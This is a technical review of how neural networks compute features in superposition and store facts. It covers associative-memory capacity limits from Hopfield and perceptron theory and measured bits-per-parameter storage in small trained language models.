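For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the required width grows only as log⁸ m if the network receives each input separately, and roughly as √m if the inputs are in superposition. These formulas describe growth and don't give practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the network would need fewer neurons than there are pairs of inputs, but far more than there are inputs.

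Since there are about m²/2 pairs, √m is roughly the fourth root of F, well below the minimum of √(F log F) neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the lower bound because the bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list in a family, while universal AND is a single fixed task. Its parameters therefore don't have to distinguish between lists. The readout does that by selecting the neurons that read a particular pair, and the width doesn't count the information in the readout. Accepting approximate answers doesn't explain the difference either, since checking whether each result exceeds 1/2 would make them exact.

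Small errors can accumulate when later layers use the results, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push values back towards 0 or 1. They outline a proof that a network of width n can then carry out logical circuits with about n^1.5 features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 4,096, that is about 262,000 features. Language models show some signs of similar error correction. Small changes to the activity of GPT-2 hardly affect its output, which Hänni and colleagues consider weak evidence, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments on large models that also suggest error correction.

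### What random neurons already compute

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can make ANDs readable without any training. If its weights are random draws from a normal distribution and its biases are zero, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The readout adds up the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When only one input is active, the two groups respond equally on average and cancel. When both are active, the first group responds more strongly, because weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel.

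A successful probe for an AND therefore doesn't show that training taught the network to compute it, or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) found that probes could read arbitrary XORs of two concepts from language models. An XOR is true when exactly one concept is present, and when the concepts are unrelated, computing it would probably help a model little. To show that the model uses such a feature, researchers have to intervene on it, as they do for autoencoder latents.

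Training on universal AND can produce a more regular version of the random layer. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with 100 inputs, three of them active, and typically 1,000 neurons. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no apparent pattern. To recover the AND of two inputs, the readout again added the neurons whose weights on those inputs had the same sign and subtracted the others. Every neuron contributed to every output, even when the network had enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own. When ten or more inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, some of which just added the two inputs.

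Networks trained on other tasks develop the distinct but overlapping sets of neurons that the theory describes. Adler and colleagues trained small networks on logical formulas and looked only at the signs of the weights. Inputs that belonged to the same AND shared patterns of positive weights much more often than expected by chance. These patterns emerged gradually during training, and accuracy broke down when the formulas became too large for the patterns to fit.

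### The compressed-computation dispute

The model behind the best-known claim that a trained network computes in superposition probably doesn't do so. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, which were usually zero and otherwise took random values between −1 and 1. One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so the obvious solution is to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

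The network's design offered another explanation. The features had random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a direct path carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, this path also added a little of every other feature to each output. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) showed that the task was equivalent to training a plain network to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M comes from the overlaps. Part of the task was therefore to reproduce Mx, a linear mixture of the inputs.

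When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network trained with the mixture and continued training it without the mixture, its error immediately rose back to that of the obvious solution. With random mixtures, increasing M lowered the error up to a point. Shi and colleagues note that these were single training runs, and how the network uses M is only partly understood. Even so, there is little reason to attribute the lower error to computation in superposition.

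In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the direct path and changed how training measured error. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well, and the obvious solution scored 28 times worse on this measure. An error of 2 counts as much as 16 errors of 1 under the fourth power, compared with four under squared error, so the fourth power penalizes ignoring a feature completely much more heavily.

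Each feature in the new network activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. To test whether a feature was identified by the set of neurons it activated, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output was for the feature whose neurons received the values, not the feature that had produced them. Sharing neurons made the outputs less accurate. They were only about 81% of the correct values, because shrinking them also reduced the interference with inactive features.

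Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely researchers correcting their own work. The outcome is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and that the result depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Language models are not trained to minimise either the squared error or the fourth power of the error.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small network with a loss equivalent to theirs, apart from a term that training cannot change. The network had to spread probability evenly over a few given tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. It too learned a set of neurons for each token, and its rare errors occurred when the active neurons happened to include all the neurons for a token that wasn't given. But this task only requires identifying features, not combining them,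 and Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use the same method.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

If shared neurons cause errors, spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons should reduce them. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026), using a task with eight clauses, each the AND of four different inputs. The network had to decide whether at least one clause was true. After training a network with eight neurons, they split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and continued training both the original network and the split one.

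| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Inputs divided at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Inputs of each clause kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

The random division is the fairer comparison, because keeping clauses together gives the network information about the task that the original network had to learn. Kong and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer collisions, which occur when one neuron reads all the inputs of two clauses. For clauses of four inputs, halving the number of inputs per neuron while doubling the number of neurons reduces the expected number of collisions to about 1/128 of its original value. Total feature capacity generally rose along with accuracy, as expected if fewer collisions caused the improvement.

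Extra neurons alone were not enough, since networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when the split neurons shared inputs. The number of nonzero weights doesn't fully measure information, because the positions of the zeros can carry information too. The experiment therefore shows that a network can run short of neurons before weights, but it doesn't measure storage capacity in bits.

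The method also improved image classifiers, where random division worked about as well as grouping related inputs. On one task, an undivided network needed about 1.2 times as many weights to match a divided network that had started with 32 neurons. The gains shrank as the original networks became wider, but remained larger if the number of image categories also grew. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

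## How does a weight matrix store facts, and what is the theoretical limit?

A weight matrix stores a fact by linking two directions, one for the question and one for the answer. Many facts can share the same weights, just as many features can share the dimensions of a layer, and they interfere with one another for the same reason. For simple memories in large networks, mathematicians and physicists have calculated storage limits ranging from about 0.14 to 2 bits per weight.

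### Adding facts together in one matrix

An associative memory returns a stored value when it receives the matching key. In the simplest kind, keys and values are both lists of n numbers. Write x_i for the key of fact i and y_i for its value. Multiplying every entry of y_i by every entry of x_i gives an n-by-n table called the outer product, y_i x_iᵀ. The memory is the sum of these tables for all N facts:

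W = y_1 x_1ᵀ + y_2 x_2ᵀ + ... + y_N x_Nᵀ

Researchers call this a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. To look up fact j, the network multiplies W by the key x_j:

W x_j = (x_j · x_j) y_j + the sum of (x_i · x_j) y_i over all other facts i

The first term is the signal, which points toward the right answer. The rest is cross-talk, in which every other fact adds its value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. Keys at right angles to each other cause no cross-talk, but a memory with more than n facts always has some. The network then scores each possible answer by the dot product of its value with the output, and picks the one with the highest score.

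For example, suppose France, Japan and Kenya have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi have values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The three outer products add up to a matrix with rows (0.52, −0.64) and (0.36, 1.48). The table compares it with a second matrix, which has rows (−0.2, −0.4) and (−1, 1).

| Matrix | Query | Paris | Tokyo | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | France | **0.52** | 0.36 | −0.20 |
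| Sum | Japan | −0.64 | **1.48** | 1.40 |
| Sum | Kenya | −0.20 | **1.40** | 1.00 |
| Second matrix | France | **−0.20** | −1.00 | −0.44 |
| Second matrix | Japan | −0.40 | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| Second matrix | Kenya | −0.44 | 0.20 | **0.47** |

The sum returns "Tokyo" for Kenya because Kenya's key has an overlap of 0.8 with Japan's, which adds 0.8 times the value for Tokyo to the value for Nairobi. The second matrix also has four weights, but it gives the correct output for all three countries. The simple sum is therefore not the best way to set the weights, and a storage limit can refer either to one rule for setting them or to the best possible weights.

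### Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network uses each stored pattern as both key and value. It has n neurons, each either +1 or −1, with a connection between every pair. The network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, and each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input until none of them change. If the weights are a sum of outer products, the network should settle on the original pattern.

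When a network of n neurons stores N random patterns, each neuron's input is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus cross-talk with a standard deviation of √(N/n), as a UCSD course handout shows. When N is 0.14n, the standard deviation is 0.37, and about 0.4% of the neurons take the wrong sign at the first step, which adds to the noise at the next step. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks* that the memory works up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Below this limit, the network settles on states that match the stored patterns almost perfectly.

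Each random pattern contains n bits, so 0.14n patterns contain 0.14n² bits. The matrix has about n² entries, which gives 0.14 bits per weight. Because the connection between two neurons has the same strength in both directions, only half the entries are independent, and counting only those doubles the figure to 0.28. Both figures are slightly too high, since a few of the recalled bits are wrong.

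A network can store far fewer patterns if recall must be perfect. For all nN bits to be right, the chance that a given bit is wrong, roughly e^(−n/2N), has to be below 1/(nN). This limits N to about n/(4 ln n). A network of 10,000 neurons could then store about 270 patterns instead of 1,400.

### Binary weights and the Willshaw network

The Willshaw network can store a lot even though each weight is a single bit. A weight starts at 0 and becomes 1 as soon as any stored pair of patterns activates both neurons that the weight connects. The patterns must be sparse, with only a few active neurons each.

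Suppose that *a* of the *n* neurons are active in every key and every value, and that storing the pairs has set a fraction *p* of the weights to 1. When the network receives a key, an output neuron fires if all *a* of its connections from the active key neurons are 1. A neuron that should stay silent fires with probability about *p^a*. To keep nearly all *n* neurons correct, *p^a* must be about 1/*n*, so *a* must be about log2(*n*) / log2(1/*p*).

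Each pair sets a² weights to 1, so storing N pairs leaves a fraction of about e^(−Na²/n²) of the weights at 0. Each value carries about a log2 n bits. Combining these gives a total of n² × ln(1/(1 − p)) × log2(1/p) bits, where p is the fraction of weights at 1. The total is largest when half the weights are 1, where it equals n² ln 2 bits, or 0.69 bits per weight. This simple rule therefore achieves 69% of the counting limit.

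Palm calculated in 1980 that, for random sparse patterns, a 100-by-100 matrix can store more than 6,500 bits (0.65 per weight) and a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix more than 688,000 (0.69 per weight). Stricter definitions of recall give lower capacities. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) found that related networks with tens of thousands of neurons were still far below their theoretical limits. It also points out that the Willshaw rule only strengthens connections, so a network that keeps learning eventually has every weight at 1 and can't recall anything.

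Hopfield-type networks also tolerate crude weights. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) calculates that capacity stays similar when Hebbian sums are reduced to one-bit weights. As patterns become sparser, the capacity approaches the maximum possible with one-bit weights.

### The perceptron limit

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how much a single neuron can store with the best possible weights. The neuron, called a perceptron, has n weights and answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and no otherwise. It must give a prescribed answer for each of N input patterns. There are 2^N possible sets of answers, and Cover counted how many of them some choice of weights can produce.

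Let C(N, n) be the number of different sets of yes-or-no answers that a neuron can give to N patterns in n dimensions. Wendemuth (2006) derives this number in lecture slides by adding one pattern at a time. Each set of answers to the first N patterns can be extended with at least one answer to the new one. Both answers are possible if the boundary between yes and no can pass through the new pattern while still giving the same answers to the others. Passing through that pattern uses up one of the n dimensions, so C(N, n − 1) sets allow both answers. Therefore C(N + 1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n − 1), provided that the patterns have no special alignment.

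For two weights and four patterns, the formula gives 8 of the 16 possible sets of answers. It gives exactly half whenever the number of patterns, N, is twice the number of weights, n. In a large network, almost every set of answers is possible slightly below two patterns per weight, and almost none is possible slightly above it. Each answer carries one bit, so the limit is 2 bits per weight.

Elizabeth Gardner obtained the same limit in the 1980s by calculating what share of all possible weights gives the right answers and when that share falls to zero. Her method also applies to a Hopfield-type network, because each neuron is a perceptron that computes its own state from the others. With the best weights, such a network of n neurons could hold 2n typical random patterns, about 14 times as many as it can hold with the sum of outer products. *Information capacity of the Hopfield model* (1985)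 proves that if the patterns can be arbitrary, no more than n can always be made stable.

The perceptron limit allows weights of any precision and applies to a single layer that gives yes-or-no answers. It therefore doesn't explain why researchers have measured about 2 bits per parameter in some trained language models.

### Memories with exponentially many patterns

Dense associative memories, which Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Such a memory compares the query with every stored pattern, raises each similarity to a high power or uses it as an exponent, and adds up the patterns weighted by the results. If the query has a similarity of 0.9 to the right pattern and 0.3 to a wrong one, the right pattern counts three times as much in a sum weighted by similarity alone. If both similarities are raised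 to the tenth power, it counts about 59,000 times as much, so cross-talk almost disappears. Attention in transformers weights its inputs in a similar way.

This doesn't break the counting limit, because the memory has to keep every pattern to compare it with the query. A memory with 100 neurons and a million patterns stores 100 million numbers, each +1 or −1, which amount to 100 million bits. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but so does the number of parameters. The limit also holds if the network stores the patterns in its connections. A network of n neurons with a connection for every group of four can hold on the order of n³ patterns of n bits each, or n⁴ bits in total, and it has on the order of n⁴ connections.

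*Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* reports that an ordinary Hopfield network with n neurons and only about n²/2 weights can store exponentially many stable patterns. The network learned all of them from a vanishingly small fraction of the patterns. This can only work if the patterns follow a rule the network can learn, whereas the counting limit applies to arbitrary patterns.

### The exact limit for a linear memory

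Hopfield networks reproduce whole patterns, but a language model only has to choose the right token from a fixed list. In 2026 two groups found the exact limit for a memory of this kind. Each of N facts has its own random key and its own random value, both of width n. The memory is a single n-by-n matrix, and it stores a fact if the right value scores higher than all N − 1 others. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated that in large networks the best possible matrix can store all N facts as long as

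N ln N < n²/2

They derived this for a simplified problem in which each key has its own list of possible answers. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved the same limit for the original problem, in which all keys share one list.

The logarithm is natural, since Giorlandino and colleagues rewrite (1/N)^N as e^(−N log N). N facts, each with N possible values, contain about N log2 N bits, which equals N ln N / ln 2. At the limit this is n²/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.72 bits per weight. This figure is calculated from the threshold and is not one of the theorems. It leaves out the keys and values themselves, which the theory treats as given. For a width of 1,000, the formula allows about 46,500 facts in a million weights, but the keys and values of those facts contain another 93 million numbers.

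A short estimate shows where the logarithm comes from. In a simple sum of outer products, the right answer scores about 1 and each wrong answer gets a random score with a standard deviation of √N/n. The highest of N wrong scores is typically √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. Setting that highest score equal to 1 gives n² = 2N ln N, which is the proven limit.

The simple sum recalls every fact only up to N ln N = n²/8, which is a quarter of the optimum, or 0.18 bits per weight. Between this limit and the optimum, it still gets almost every fact right. It misses a few because cross-talk affects the scores of right answers as well as wrong ones, so some right answers win by far more than necessary, while a few score below a wrong answer.

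Better weights fix the facts that a simple sum stores poorly. Barnfield and colleagues set aside a small share of the dimensions and store all the facts in the rest as a simple sum. They then find the facts whose right answer doesn't score far enough above the wrong ones, and correct them using the dimensions they set aside. Only a vanishing share of the facts needs correcting, so the corrections cause little new cross-talk.

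Training finds a similar solution. When Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices by gradient descent, the scores of wrong answers stayed normally distributed. Below the limit, the scores of right answers varied much less than in the simple sum. Their theory predicts that the right answers' scores gather just above the highest score a wrong answer is likely to reach.

Barnfield and colleagues prove by contradiction that no matrix can do better. The lead of a right answer over a wrong one is the difference between their scores, which is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. To store all the facts, a matrix must make every lead positive. With too many facts, some of the leads can be multiplied by positive numbers so that they add up to zero for every matrix. That sum would be above zero if every lead were positive, so any matrix must fail to store at least one fact.

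Under a looser test, a weight matrix can store more facts but only slightly more information. Barnfield and colleagues calculated the limit when the right answer only has to beat the average of its strongest competitors. If those competitors are the top 1% of wrong answers, their formula gives N = 0.123n², or 123,000 facts at a width of 1,000. Narrowing an answer down to the top 1% supplies log2 100, or 6.6 bits, which comes to 0.82 bits per weight, compared with 0.72 when the memory has to identify the answer exactly.

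A memory can also store more per weight by passing through a narrower layer. Giorlandino and colleagues considered a matrix that is the product of two thinner ones, with n/4 dimensions between them. Together the two have half as many weights as a full matrix but store 62% as much, or 0.89 bits per weight.

These limits describe very large networks, and real ones approach them slowly. The matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that changes the limit to n² = 2N ln N − 3N ln ln N. At a width of 1,000, this would allow about 67,000 facts, or 1.07 bits per weight, so matrices of practical size can exceed 0.72 bits per weight.

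The table brings together the large-network limits. None of them counts the numbers that make up the keys and values.

| Memory | What it has to return | Limit | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, simple sum | n-bit patterns with few errors | 0.14n patterns | 0.14 |
| Linear, simple sum | The best of N values | N ln N = n²/8 | 0.18 |
| Willshaw, one-bit weights | Sparse patterns with few errors | n² ln 2 bits | 0.69 |
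| Linear, best weights | The best of N values | N ln N = n²/2 | 0.72 |
| Perceptron, best weights | A yes or no for each pattern | 2n answers | 2 |

### How an MLP stores facts

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an MLP acts as a memory in which each neuron's incoming weights are a key and its outgoing weights are a value. At a width of 4,096, one neuron has 8,192 weights. If every 16-bit fact had its own neuron, the MLP would store only about 0.002 bits per weight. Trained models store far more than that, so facts have to share neurons.

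*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) showed how this sharing can work. The first matrix of its MLP starts from random weights, so each of the m neurons responds to many keys. Each neuron's outgoing weights are a sum of the values of all the facts, each weighted according to how the neuron responds to that fact's key. Averaged over many neurons, the output is close to the sum of all values, each multiplied by a power of the overlap between its key and the query. If the power is 3, a value whose key has an overlap of 0.1 is multiplied by only 0.001. The MLP thus suppresses cross-talk as a dense associative memory does, but without a separate neuron for each fact.

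The number of facts this MLP can store grows in proportion to its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues found the same growth when they trained MLPs on random keys and values. They also proved that a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens can store the facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, provided it has enough of them. Finding facts in a transformer's MLPs therefore doesn't prove that only MLPs could store them.

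The logarithmic factors in the proof were very large. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between the guarantee and the counting limit at a factor of about (log N)^11 for N facts, or more than 3 trillion for a million facts. The construction works far better than that in practice, but the proof did not show why trained models store facts so efficiently.

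Dugan and colleagues reduced the gap by splitting the work into two steps. An MLP first converts each key into a short code for the answer, and a linear layer then expands the code to full width. The code can be short because it only has to resemble the right answer more than it resembles any other, and the number of dimensions needed to give N answers nearly orthogonal directions grows only with log N. Their MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction.

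Garcia and colleagues found a simpler construction in 2026. It uses two random matrices, and each neuron multiplies its response to the query under one matrix by its response under the other. The outgoing weights are a plain sum of outer products, as in the linear memory, except that each neuron's response to a key takes the place of the key itself. Averaged over the neurons, the memory compares keys by the square of their overlap. With random keys and values, the right answer leads every other by at least

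1 − C √(N ln N / (mn))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. The lead is positive if mn, and therefore the number of parameters P, is at least of order N ln N. Turned around, P parameters can store on the order of P/log P facts. The counting limit has the same form, so no design can improve on this growth if every parameter has a fixed number of bits.

The construction assumes exact real numbers. With limited precision, the total number of bits it needs grows by another logarithmic factor. The construction also gives little information about the constant factor. Even an improved version, which fits its weights to the data, needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as MLPs trained by gradient descent. The number of parameters needed rises further if the keys or values cluster together, as they do in real language models.

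Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own outputs, after a correction for correlations between its neurons. The proof rearranges the formula and holds for an untrained MLP too, provided the correction exists. The result offers a way to analyse an MLP, but doesn't show that training adds facts one by one.

### Why a usable memory needs a margin

In a transformer, an MLP rarely receives the exact key it has stored, because attention collects the query from the surrounding text along with some irrelevant information. In the example of the three capitals, the second matrix gives Tokyo a score of 1.00 for Japan and Nairobi a score of 0.92. If attention mixes one fifth of France's key into the query, the scores become 0.80 for Tokyo and 0.83 for Nairobi, and the answer is wrong.

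The margin is the right answer's lead over its closest competitor. To test how much it matters, Garcia and colleagues trained a transformer block to find a key among irrelevant tokens, then froze the block and inserted MLPs that had learned the facts separately. An MLP stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the whole block became accurate only when the margins were clearly above zero. More irrelevant tokens made the queries noisier.

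A margin reduces capacity without changing how capacity grows. In the formula above, raising the guaranteed margin from zero to one half takes four times as many weights for the same number of facts. The transformer block can therefore still store on the order of P/log P facts, as long as the noise stays below a level that depends on the margin and on how strongly the MLP reacts to small changes.

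Garcia and colleagues also replaced the MLP in a one-layer transformer with another MLP in which 10% of the facts were changed. The transformer then gave the new answers without further training, and its predictions for other text hardly changed. This confirms that the MLP held the facts in that small model, which Garcia's team had designed to store them there.

### Memorising N labels with √N parameters

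The theorems that seem to break the counting limit rely on very precise parameters, as explained earlier. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed how a network can use this precision to memorise the labels of N points with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network is 12 neurons wide and has about √N layers. It works in three stages:

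1. The network projects all the points onto a line, keeping them at least a distance of 2 apart.
2. It divides the line into about √(N log N) intervals. For each interval, the weights contain two very long whole numbers. One consists of the positions of all the points in the interval, written one after another in binary, and the other consists of their labels. The network selects the two numbers for the interval that contains its input.
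3. It reads the first number piece by piece until it finds the position of the input. It then reads the label from the same place in the second number.

For example, if four points in an interval have the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, the network can store them as the binary number 1011, which is 11 in decimal. To find the third label, it extracts the third digit. Each extraction takes a few layers, which is why the network has to be so deep. With a million points and logarithms to base 2, there are about 4,500 intervals of about 220 points each. If every label is one bit, each label number is about 220 bits long, and the position numbers are even longer.

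Vardi and colleagues prove that P parameters of B bits each can memorise at most on the order of PB + P log P labels. A network that memorises N labels with √N parameters therefore needs about √N bits per parameter, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is again about N bits in total. They also show that about N/B parameters are enough for any B up to √N. At a fixed precision of 16 or 32 bits, the number of parameters must grow almost in proportion to N.

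Increasing the precision of the weights beyond √N bits doesn't reduce the number of parameters any further. A ReLU network with P parameters can produce every possible labelling of at most roughly P² points, however precise its weights are, so N points need at least roughly √N parameters. The network needs layers to extract the bits of a long weight, and those layers have parameters of their own.

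The points must also be clearly separated. Without that condition, memorising any N points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) builds on the same construction for networks that must also give the right label when the input changes slightly. One of its designs again uses about √N parameters with about √N bits each.

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) extended the result to transformers that predict one token after each of N texts. The number of parameters needed barely depends on the length of the texts, because attention applies the same weights at every position.

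These theorems show what a network could represent, but not what it would learn in training. Nichani and colleagues note that training cannot produce such networks with weights of ordinary precision, whereas one step of gradient descent can produce the simple sum of outer products. For language models with 16-bit or 32-bit weights, the relevant prediction is that storage in bits grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

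## How many bits per parameter do trained language models store?

When researchers give language models more random information than they can hold, the models usually store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Theory predicts that storage at a fixed precision grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but not how many bits per parameter training achieves. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits with facts about invented people, and Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 with random strings. Basareh and colleagues measured about 2.2 with random three-part facts, although they present their findings as a departure from proportional growth.

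### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li used the invented biographies described earlier, each containing 47.6 bits besides the person's name. They trained a modernised version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. The number of people, N, ranged from 10,000 to 10 million. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, almost always in a biography with new sentences in a new order.

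They calculated the stored information from the models' losses. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Adding up the losses on all the tokens of a birth date gives −ln of the probability of the whole date. Only tokens that carry information about the person count, so the losses on phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from" drop out. If A is the average total loss on a person's name and B the average total loss on the attributes, then

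bits per parameter = N × [(27.3 − A/ln 2) + (47.6 − B/ln 2)] / P

Dividing by ln 2 converts a loss into bits. Picking one of the 160 million possible names takes 27.3 bits, and picking one set of attributes takes 47.6, so each bracket is the total information to be learned minus what the model still lacks. A perfect model has a B of 0, but its A cannot fall below ln N because no model can predict whose biography comes next. For a million people, a model can therefore learn at most 7.3 bits per name.

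The formula gives a lower bound on the information in the weights. Suppose a person's university is drawn at random from 300, and the weights have only four possible settings. Under each setting, the probabilities the model gives the 300 universities add up to 1. Even if training always finds the best setting, the probabilities of the right answers add up to at most 4 over all 300 cases, so their average is at most 4/300. By the same reasoning, a model that gives the right university an average probability of p needs at least 300p settings, or log2(300p) bits. Allen-Zhu and Li extend this argument to a whole dataset of names and attributes.

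The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned almost all of the data when it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference, though models with a single block did slightly worse. Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the attributes with random codes, varying the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of options for each part of a code from 10 to 10,000. The best models again stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

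*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeats the biography test with models that pass their activity through the same blocks several times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without this looping. Reusing weights adds computation but no new settings, so it doesn't raise the counting limit on storage.

A model can sometimes continue a text it has memorised without being able to answer questions about it. To check for this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models could answer from nearly everything they had memorised. Accuracy was noticeably lower, by a factor of about 1.2, only for models right at their storage limit.

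### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, the 47.6 bits about one person take up about 24 parameters. A birth date takes 8 parameters, an employer 4 and a pronoun half a parameter. In a set of a million people, recording the name as well brings the total to about 27. A fact with V equally likely answers takes (log2 V)/2 parameters, so a fact with a million possible answers takes only twice as many parameters as one with a thousand.

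At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for the attributes of about 290 million people. This is 1.75 gigabytes, one eighth of the space the model's weights take up at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimated that these sources contain fewer than 20.5 billion words but did not measure how much knowledge the words contain, so their comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits per word. It also applies the 2-bit rate to a model 14 times larger than any they tested in this way.

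The conversion only applies to facts a model has seen often enough. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that Lu's team measured capacity after 50 to 200 passes, although their own results kept improving up to 1,000. The estimate therefore includes both the parameters needed to store the facts and the extra parameters needed to learn them in so few passes.

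### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 equally likely options. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. The models followed the GPT-2 design, with one to eight blocks, and trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings per step.

The measure of memory was how much a model helps to compress the strings. A method called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store a token in about log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the model gave it. A model that knows nothing about a string gives each token a probability of 1/2,048 and saves no space. If training raises the probability of every correct token to 1/2, the string takes up 64 bits, so the model has memorised the other 640. For a set of N strings,

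memorised bits = 704N − the sum of log2(1/p) over all tokens in the set

Because the strings are random, all of this saving is memorisation.

Morris and colleagues trained each model on different-sized sets of strings and took the largest amount it memorised as its capacity. Models memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. In one model, it fell again for sets of 4 million and 8 million strings, because the model was still learning them when training ended. With 8 million strings, each one appeared only about 256 times during training.

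Capacity varied with the model's shape. The table shows six of the 16 shapes that Morris and colleagues tested, with weights at two levels of precision.

| Blocks | Width | Parameters | Bits per parameter, 16-bit | Bits per parameter, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80,400 | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 64 | 235,000 | 3.94 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.06 million | 3.53 | 3.78 |
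| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 3.65 | 3.96 |
| Average of all 16 | | | 3.51 | 3.83 |

A model with one wide block and a model with eight narrow ones stored the fewest bits per parameter, but storage per parameter did not rise or fall steadily with depth or width. A straight line fitted to the 16-bit results has a slope of 3.64 bits per parameter. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, also gives about 3.6.

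Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised average storage by only 9%, or about a third of a bit per weight. At these precisions, the number format is therefore not the main limit on what the models store.

Morris and colleagues tested the proportional rule by predicting how much a two-block model would memorise if they changed the length of the strings or the number of possible tokens. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average. Raising the number of possible tokens from 128 to 2,048 added 246,000 parameters, all in the embedding table, and the model memorised 900,000 more bits, or about 3.7 bits per added parameter. The embedding table therefore stored information about as efficiently as the model as a whole.

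These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test with a model of 2.2 million parameters already trained on Wikipedia text. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, doubling the training time added only 2 to 4%. They also checked the measure on 1,024 strings the model had never seen, and found less than a quarter of a bit per string.

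### Why the required width grows so slowly

As described earlier, Basareh and colleagues searched for the narrowest one-block transformer that could memorise a whole set of random facts. Each dataset had n entities and three relations, with a random object for every combination, so N = 3n. The best fit was

width = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

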